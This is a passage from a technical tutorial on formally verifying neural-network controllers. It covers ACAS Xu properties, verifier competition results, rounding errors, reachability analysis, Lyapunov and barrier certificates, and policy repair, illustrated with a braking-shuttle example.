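| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |

The three pieces marked "yes" cover all speeds from 0 to 2, so the braking limit holds.

Tighter limits require more pieces with the interval bound. Above 1 metre per second, that bound is always 1 plus the width of the piece, so proving a limit of 1.1 would take ten pieces in that range, and no number of pieces could prove a limit of exactly 1. The linear bound proves a limit of 1 immediately. Most verifiers also periodically run the network on actual inputs to look for counterexamples. If the limit were 0.8, testing the middle speed of 1 metre per second would immediately find one.

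Dividing up the input ranges works only if there are few inputs. Dividing each of 5 inputs into ten parts makes 100,000 boxes, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and no computer could check 10³⁰⁷² boxes. For such problems, verifiers instead split the analysis into cases according to whether individual ReLU units are active. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can divide the inputs on small problems and splits on ReLU units for larger networks.

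### Sound and complete

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. A verifier may also answer "unknown", and one that always did so would be sound but useless.

Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they failed to prove a true braking limit on the first attempt. Checking every combination of active and inactive units is both sound and complete. A program that looks for counterexamples and declares the property true when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but not sound. The audit tool in the steel-mill study wasn't sound either.

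Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous policy, while an incomplete one wastes time or leaves a good policy without a proof. In practice, every complete verifier also becomes incomplete when run with a time limit.

### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

The field's standard test is a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. The system's table of the best manoeuvre for each situation took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. The prototype replaced the table with the networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes.

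Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and returns a score for each of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

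Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover a continuous range of inputs. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to check them:

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
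| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | Each proved for 1 network |
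| 7 | With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted for 1 network |

The totals were 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts, and the runs that finished took about ten days of computing. In a simpler comparison, Reluplex solved all eight problems, and ordinary solvers did much worse. Z3, which handled the short steel-mill programs, solved none of the eight within four hours.

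The 35 refutations of property 2 show how counterexamples can expose a bad requirement. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The researchers investigated this behavior and judged it acceptable.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

At VNN-COMP 2026, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The set has grown since 2017 because researchers extended the first four properties to all 45 networks. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. The computers were faster than in 2017 and had graphics processors, but most of the speedup probably comes from better bounds.

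The competition's main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, and 13 programs entered. Programs gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

| Verifier | Place | Problems solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
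| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that looks for a counterexample, tries linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither works. Its score suggests that nearly half the problems are easy. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it. Each problem covered small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so X was a tiny region. The same verifier solved only 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and 38 of 60 on a benchmark chosen to be hard. A control policy usually has a small network and few inputs, which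 makes verification easier, but its X may be the whole operating domain.

The column of wrong answers probably undercounts them. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, so the organisers can catch a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may use a better method, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

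### Rounding errors

Nearly all of these verifiers analyse the network as a formula over real numbers, but the computer on the vehicle rounds after almost every operation. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number formula and still wrong about the program that runs. All the verifiers they tested had this weakness.

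*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) gives the example of x / (|x| + 1), a function some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. If the shuttle's network ended in this function, a proof that it never brakes less at a higher speed would hold for the formula but not for the vehicle. A difference that small wouldn't matter to the brakes, although fifteen millionths of a millimetre was enough to stall a program in the steel mill.

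Checking the actual code would avoid the problem, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 per cent, gave the wrong one for 3 per cent, and left the rest undecided.

Rounding also makes verification competitions hard to judge. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke a property's constraints by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be scored as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If it violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another program's proof.

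An engineer can protect a proof from rounding errors by leaving a margin. If the verifier proves that the shuttle's braking rate never exceeds 1.49, rounding errors of up to 0.01 can't push it past the limit of 1.5, but someone still has to show that the errors stay that small. Szász and colleagues suggest another possible solution, fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known maximum.

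### Mapping the unsafe region

One counterexample shows that a policy can fail but reveals little about how often or where. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that look for all the inputs in X whose outputs lie in Y. If the shuttle's braking limit were 0.8, this unsafe region would be every speed above 0.8. Engineers can use the region to decide where to train the policy further, or when a fallback controller should take over.

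Computing the exact region is even harder than finding one counterexample, so most methods approximate it. The survey's figures below cover two of its four tasks. VCAS concerns aircraft collision avoidance, and Dubin's rejoin requires one simulated aircraft to join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
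| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP uses linear bounds, and the two ProVe methods use random samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which uses ideas from random forests, a technique that combines many decision trees, and then refines its regions with further samples. On VCAS, the approximate methods are hundreds or thousands of times faster than the exact one, but they miss about a tenth of the unsafe region, and a fallback controller that relied on one of these maps would not step in there.

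The sampling methods also give a weaker guarantee. According to *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), ε-ProVe ensures with a chosen confidence that at most a chosen share of the points it labels safe are actually unsafe. If more than 0.5 per cent of a single box were unsafe, the chance that 1,379 random samples from it would all be safe would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.001. So if they are all safe, the engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 0.5 per cent of the box is unsafe. Getting the same confidence for 1,000 boxes at once takes 2,757 samples in each.

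Even 0.5 per cent of a control policy's inputs can matter a great deal. On the shuttle, that fraction is a band of speeds 0.01 metres per second wide. A shuttle that stops from 2 metres per second passes through every lower speed, so it would enter that band on every run.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a network's output is safe, given a probability distribution over its inputs. The method uses linear bounds to sort boxes of inputs into proved safe, proved unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower limit, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is the upper limit.

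Suppose again that the shuttle's braking limit is 0.8, and that its speed follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The verifier proves that speeds up to 0.75 are safe (probability 0.69) and that speeds from 0.85 upwards are unsafe (0.07), so the probability of a safe output is between 0.69 and 0.93. If the verifier narrows the undecided band to speeds between 0.79 and 0.81, the range shrinks to between 0.816 and 0.864, around the true value of 0.841. Li and colleagues narrow the range faster by always splitting the most probable undecided box and by using samples to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. These bounds are guaranteed only for the assumed distribution, and a policy's own actions affect which inputs it receives.

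### From single decisions to trajectories

The braking limit could also be proved for a network that never brakes. A network that always brakes at 0.5 passes too, but from 2 metres per second it takes 4 metres to stop, which is a metre too far. Proving that the network is insensitive to small errors doesn't help much either. When the speed sensor reads 0.1 too low, each braking rate is off by at most 0.1, yet the shuttle still breaks the distance limit. Marzari and colleagues point out that, for policies in general, errors that are harmless at every step can add up over a long run.

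The proof also doesn't show that the shuttle stays inside X. On level ground it does, because it only slows down. On a hill steep enough to add more than 1 metre per second every second, the shuttle would speed up even while braking and would soon exceed every speed the proof covers.

In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so several networks may run during one encounter, but each of the ten properties applies to only one network at a time. Proving that a network never returns "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead also does not show whether the turn it advises will prevent a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

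## Verifying the controller together with the system it steers

Closed-loop verification proves a property of whole trajectories, so it needs a model of the plant as well as the network. It must also catch mistakes that break a limit only later. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 2 metres per second, and its policy waits one second after the stop signal before braking at the maximum allowed 1.5 metres per second squared. The shuttle would roll 2 metres while it waited and another 1.33 metres while it braked, stopping a third of a metre too far.

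The shuttle crosses the 3-metre mark about 1.67 seconds after the signal, already braking as hard as it may, because it started braking too late. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.33 metres to stop, so once it has coasted for more than 0.83 seconds, or 1.67 metres, no permitted action can stop it before the mark. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) call the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable the *losing set*. A shuttle can be in the losing set before it has broken any written limit, so a check that compares each state separately with those limits will miss the problem.

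### The shuttle's stopping distance

The trained policy f brakes as soon as the signal arrives. Between 2 and 1 metres per second it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, which takes one second at an average speed of 1.5 metres per second, so the shuttle travels 1.5 metres. Below 1 metre per second the braking rate numerically equals the speed, so the shuttle loses 1 metre per second for each metre it travels. Slowing from 1 to 0 therefore takes 1 metre, for a total of 2.5 metres. The stopping distance is shorter from lower speeds, so the 3-metre limit holds for every starting speed from 0 to 2 metres per second.

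The result depends on the brakes delivering what the policy commands. If they deliver only a fraction b of it, the stopping distance is 2.5/b metres, which is 2.78 metres at 90 per cent and 5 metres at 50 per cent.

This calculation works because the shuttle has a tiny network and simple motion. A quadrotor drone has twelve state variables, equations of motion that multiply the sines and cosines of several angles, and a policy that may have hundreds of units. Nobody can write down a formula for its path, so verifiers compute with sets of states instead.

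### Forward reachability

Forward reachability starts from the set of all permitted initial states. The verifier bounds the actions the network can take in that set, uses the plant model to compute every state that could follow, and repeats this for each step up to a chosen *horizon*. The union of all these sets is the reachable set. If it contains no unsafe state, no run breaks the safety limit within the horizon.

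Verifiers can rarely compute the exact set, so they compute a larger one that certainly contains it, called an *over-approximation*. The extra states tend to multiply. Suppose the shuttle's policy reads the speed ten times a second and holds its braking rate between readings. Below 1 metre per second, each step turns a speed v into v − 0.1v, or 0.9v. A simple verifier that keeps separate ranges for the speed and the braking rate gets a much wider answer:

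| Steps | True range of speeds | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.600 | 0.500 to 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.450 to 0.540 | 0.440 to 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.295 to 0.354 | 0.244 to 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.174 to 0.209 | 0.062 to 0.321 |
| 12 | 0.141 to 0.169 | −0.002 to 0.312 |

The simple verifier pairs the fastest shuttle with the weakest braking, although the slowest shuttle is the one that brakes most weakly. So the computed range grows by 10 per cent at each step, while the true range shrinks by 10 per cent. After 12 steps the computed range includes a shuttle that rolls backwards.

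The result is worse when the analysis starts from all speeds between 0 and 2. The braking rate can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on speed never falls below 2, and after 1.6 seconds the bound on distance exceeds 3 metres. The proof therefore fails, even though the shuttle always stops within 2.5 metres.

A verifier can avoid much of this by tracking how quantities depend on each other. If it keeps the formula 0.9v, the ranges in the table stay exact. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two families of tools that differ in how much of this dependence they track. Propagative tools push a set forward one step at a time and lose precision along the way. Combinatorial tools encode the network and the plant over many steps as a single optimisation problem, which keeps the dependencies but becomes too slow for large networks.

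Akinwande and colleagues designed their own algorithm, CLIPPER, to be both fast and precise. It joins the copies of the network and the plant equations for all the steps into one calculation, and it bounds the plant's curves with straight lines, as network verifiers do for ReLU units. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either a network unit or the range of a plant variable. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

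Verifying a policy over a long horizon is still difficult. As Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) explain in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, verifying more steps is like verifying a deeper network, and bounds on deeper networks are looser. A policy with three hidden layers that makes 50 decisions becomes a calculation with 150 hidden layers, with the plant equations applied between decisions.

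### Backward reachability

A verifier can also start from the unsafe states and work out which earlier states lead there. For the shuttle, let s(v) be the stopping distance under f, which equals v up to 1 metre per second and (v² + 1)/2 above that. A shuttle that has already travelled d metres since the signal will break the limit exactly when d + s(v) > 3. Setting d to 0 gives a highest safe starting speed of √5, or about 2.23, metres per second.

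Backward analysis can also show whether a failure is due to the policy or would happen under any policy. Under the hardest permitted braking, the shuttle needs v²/3 metres to stop. At 2.5 metres per second, f needs 3.63 metres, but a policy that braked as hard as permitted would need 2.08. Above 3 metres per second, no policy can satisfy both safety limits, so more training would not help.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for general plants. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) defines a state's value as the smallest safety margin of a run from there under the worst possible disturbances. States with a value of zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*. For the shuttle under f, the value is 3 − d − s(v), which is 0.5 at the start of a stop from 2 metres per second.

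Lin and colleagues also allow for sensor errors. They treat the policy and the sensor as part of the plant and assume the worst error within a stated range. If the policy is a neural network, a network verifier bounds the actions the policy could take under any such error. They argue that this approach is less conservative than propagating sets of states forward in time. But the standard method computes the values on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the shuttle's two variables need 10,000 points and a quadrotor's twelve need 10²⁴.

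### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A proof with a 5-second horizon covers only the first 5 seconds. The shuttle whose speed sensor reads 0.1 metres per second too low has travelled only 2.79 metres by then, so the proof would succeed even though the shuttle later creeps onto the crossing.

Some proofs need no horizon. They use a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to each state and changes in a predictable direction during every run. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate that the system settles at a target state x*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give these conditions for a system that moves in steps, where g(x) is the state after x:

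- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), for some κ > 0

The conditions must hold throughout a *forward invariant* set, meaning a set that no run leaves once inside. Every run that starts in this set then converges to x*. In continuous time, the second condition becomes dV/dt ≤ −κV, where dV/dt is the rate at which V changes during a run.

For the shuttle, the target is a speed of 0, and V(v) = v² works. Its rate of change is −2v·f(v), which equals −2v² below 1 metre per second and −2v between 1 and 2. Both are at most −v², so the condition holds with κ = 1, and the shuttle slows towards zero from every starting speed. But this certificate guarantees only that the speed is at most 2e^(−t/2), which takes 7.4 seconds to fall to 0.05 metres per second. It therefore cannot prove that f meets the 5-second requirement, although the shuttle actually reaches that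 speed in 4 seconds.

A barrier certificate h proves safety. It needs three properties:

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state
- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state
- dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α > 0

The third condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. For the shuttle, h = 3 − d − s(v) meets all three conditions. During a run, d grows exactly as fast as s(v) shrinks, so h stays constant. Because h starts at 0.5 or more, the shuttle never passes 3 metres.

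### Checking a learned certificate

The shuttle's barrier was easy to find because its stopping distance has a formula. For harder plants, engineers often train a second neural network as the certificate. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a cycle in which the certificate network trains on sampled states, and a solver then uses the full plant model to check the conditions everywhere. Any state the solver finds that breaks a condition can go into the next round of training.

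Suppose the first candidate certificate for the shuttle were h = 3 − d − 1.5v. It meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because at 1.8 metres per second with 0.3 metres travelled, h is 0 and falling at 0.3 per second. The shuttle would still stop safely from that state, after travelling 2.42 metres in total, so the counterexample refutes the certificate, but the policy may still be safe.

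To check a learned Lyapunov function, Li, Zhong and colleagues combine the policy, the plant equations and the certificate into a single function F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), which must never be positive. They give this to α,β-CROWN, which bounds it and splits the inputs as it would for a network. The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, but the condition needs to hold only where V is below some level ρ. They therefore ask it to prove that every x in a box satisfies at least one of two statements:

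- V(x) ≥ ρ
- F(x) ≤ 0, and g(x) is still in the box

A run that starts inside the box with V below ρ then never leaves that region, because each step keeps it in the box and lowers V.

The target state is hard to verify because V and F are both zero there. For the shuttle with 0.1-second steps, V = v² and κ = 0.05, simple interval bounds allow F to be as high as 0.000081 at speeds from 0 to 0.01. Splitting this range lowers the bound, but it always stays positive on the piece that touches zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues accept a tiny positive tolerance or leave out a small region around the target, in which case the proof shows only that runs reach that region.

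### Near collisions with perfect sensors

The ACAS Xu networks from the previous section passed many checks of single decisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the networks prevent collisions. They assumed idealized conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real system would face harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

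An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft under control flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

Bak and Tran changed the system by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reached the network. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs in the region of interest, and a computer can run it on each one, without any reasoning about its layers. They worked backwards from the collisions:

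1. Divide all the unsafe states into small pieces. The first attempt used 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 positions, 11 own speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion.
2. For each piece, compute the exact set of states one second earlier that would lead to it under the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep the states where they really would have given that advisory.
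4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the piece is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. The researchers then replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened.

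In one example, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but there isn't enough time. Responding at a longer range might fix that. In a more worrying example, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network advises a turn that takes it back into that path. A system can cause collisions that would not have happened without it and still do well on the measure developers often use, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system.

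In a third example, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but are far apart as inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They also tried to prove safety for a smaller operating domain. The system with rounded inputs was safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, where a finer grid led to a near collision at 964.1 feet per second when using the original networks.

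The proof covers the system with rounding, so it applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft uses the same rounding. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, which could fall between two checks. Finally, 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so few unmanned aircraft would fly at the speeds the proof covers.

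### How many simulations would have found it

Bak and Tran ran random simulations of the original networks under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. They simulated 100 batches of level encounters, in which both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and 100 batches of encounters in which the aircraft lose vertical separation.

| | Level encounters | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
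| Near collisions per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own speed in any near collision, simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed that the backward search found | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

At 0.07 near collisions per batch, an engineer who ran 1.5 million simulations of the second kind would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing none. Simulation also found problems only at low own speeds, even with 150 million runs of each kind. Because the simulations drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range, these numbers do not predict how often near collisions would happen in real traffic.

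Backward search was also fast. An earlier forward method took 227 processor-hours to prove that a simplified horizontal system was safe at one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran's method proved safety at the same two speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks in 60.6 seconds on a 128-processor machine. The two proofs are not equivalent, because Bak and Tran's method used rounding and the earlier one did not.

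### Work on collision avoidance since 2022

One line of work analyzes the physics and the network separately. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes this approach for vertical collision avoidance. A logical proof about the aircraft's motion establishes which actions are safe in each state, with no time limit on the guarantee. A verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses one of those actions, without following whole trajectories.

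For the shuttle, such a rule would be to brake at v²/(2r) or harder when it is moving at speed v with r metres left, because braking constantly at that rate stops it exactly at the mark. f breaks this rule at 0.1 metres per second with 1 centimetre left, although the shuttle never reaches that state from a permitted start. The verifier would therefore also need to prove that such states cannot occur.

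Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have concentrated on matching the original tables. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compress the tables of HCAS (for turns) and VCAS (for climbs and descents), two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, into neural networks. They run each network at every grid point of its table and use a small extra table to store the correct answers for the points it gets wrong. The networks are right for at least 97 per cent of the points. Each network and its extra table together are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

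This guarantees agreement with the table at the grid points, which is verification if the table is the specification. It doesn't show that the table prevents collisions, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that researchers had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. HCAS also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it leaves out encounters between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which caused most of the near collisions Bak and Tran found.

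### What the tools can prove in 2026

A yearly friendly competition shows what general-purpose tools can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 control tasks. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables. The networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse on their own. These six tasks show the range of results:

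| Task | State variables | Horizon | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, CORA reached no answer |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
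| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found violations |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |

The number of state variables does not explain which tasks are hard to verify. The cart has only four, but its controller makes 50 decisions a second, and each one adds some over-approximation. CORA succeeded after its developers cut the starting range of each variable to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set kept expanding until it was too large to be useful.

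The tools gave almost the same set of answers as in 2025. The biggest change was speed. JuliaReach verified the double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40.

The competition also includes a vertical collision avoidance task. The aircraft is descending and starts about 130 feet above the intruder, and it must stay more than 100 feet away for ten seconds. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration the advisory allows, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

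The tools found violations at descent rates of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, but the networks may not be the cause. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder comes within 100 feet of it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration the task allows, a third of gravity. Some starting states are therefore already in the losing set, so no policy could pass.

### When the proof fails

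When a verifier reports a possible violation, an engineer should first find out whether it is real. CORA begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. If no run fails, the reported violation may come from bounds that are too loose.

Splitting the starting set usually tightens the bounds on the states the system can reach. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and verified each one. JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for a cart on a spring. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables that need splitting, since cutting each of 12 variables in half gives 4,096 pieces.

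If verification takes too long, the engineer can shrink the operating domain. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a starting range a hundredth as wide in six of its variables, and could verify docking after the tool's developers halved the range of starting speeds. The proof is then useful only if something keeps the system inside the smaller domain, such as a separate speed limiter for the shuttle.

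Sometimes the policy itself has to change. Blocking the last action before the violation often doesn't work, because the state may already be in the losing set, as with the shuttle that waits one second. ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, considers earlier actions. It works on policies that divide the state space into cells and always take the same action within a cell.

1. Run forward reachability until some set of states would enter the unsafe region.
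2. Look for a different action there that keeps every following state safe.
3. If there isn't one, go back a step and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Repeat until one turns up or the search reaches the start.
4. Choose a single action for each affected cell that satisfies all the repairs together, and run reachability again from the first step that changed.

The last step matters because a repair sends the system into states it did not visit before. On a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained policies and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Given the losing set in advance, it took about 2 seconds and changed about 8 per cent of the policy's behaviour. Fine-tuning the same policies on the verifier's counterexamples also led to safety proofs, but took 25 seconds and changed about 97 per cent. Another retraining method, which was given only the unsafe states,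 left some violations in every policy.

In a driving task, a policy had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then proved the policy safe. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original fault was a rare failure or the result of a loose bound, since the simulated runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. A thousand runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

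ReachECO also proved three repaired docking policies safe until docking, although the competition's docking task remains unsolved. The different type of policy probably explains much of this success, because every state in a cell gets the same action and the verifier doesn't need to bound a network's output.

Ordinary neural networks can instead be trained with the verifier in the loop. Wu and colleagues start with a normally trained policy and try to prove it safe for one step, then two, and so on. Whenever the verifier's bounds overlap the unsafe region, they add a training penalty, and they keep training on starting regions that came close to a violation at earlier steps. If a single policy can't cover every starting state, they train further policies for the rest. Their proofs cover horizons up to ten times as long as those of earlier methods.

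The training method can also make a policy much easier to verify. In the competition's navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a policy trained the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### What the proof assumes about the plant

Every proof in this section is about a mathematical model of the plant, and timing is one of the easier modeling assumptions to overlook. In the competition's single-pendulum task, three tools proved that the controller meets the specification if it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, analyzed the same network and pendulum but assumed that the controller acts continuously, and it found a run that breaks the specification.

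Some plant models are approximations learned from data. Wu and colleagues assume that a known ReLU network describes the plant exactly. If engineers fitted that network to measurements, the proof holds for the network, but it holds for the real machine only as far as the network matches it.

Engineers can assume a range of values instead of an exact one. Li, Zhong and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition that allows for disturbances. If V starts below ρ, and at each step loses at least a share κ of its value and gains at most ν from the disturbance, then V never rises above ρ, provided ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the shuttle with V = v, ρ = 2 and steps of a tenth of a second, κ is 0.05, so ν can be up to 0.1 metres per second per step. The shuttle therefore stays within its proved speed range on every hill except those steep enough to overpower its brakes.

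But this result does not limit the stopping distance. On a hill that adds 0.9 metres per second every second, the shuttle's speed settles at 0.9 metres per second and it rolls through the crossing. The distance limit needs a separate proof with its own range of conditions. On level ground, brakes that deliver between 90 and 100 per cent of the commanded rate stop the shuttle within 2.78 metres. An engineer has to measure the real brakes to find out whether they stay within that range.

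## Validating in simulation by searching for failures

A proof can cover every brake condition from 90 to 100 per cent, but it doesn't show how often the real brakes will be worse than that. Sometimes there is no proof, because the policy or the plant is too complicated for the verifier. Engineers then run the policy in a simulator thousands or millions of times and look for runs that break the specification. The simulator only has to return what happened in each run, so the policy can be any size and engineers don't need to know how it works inside.

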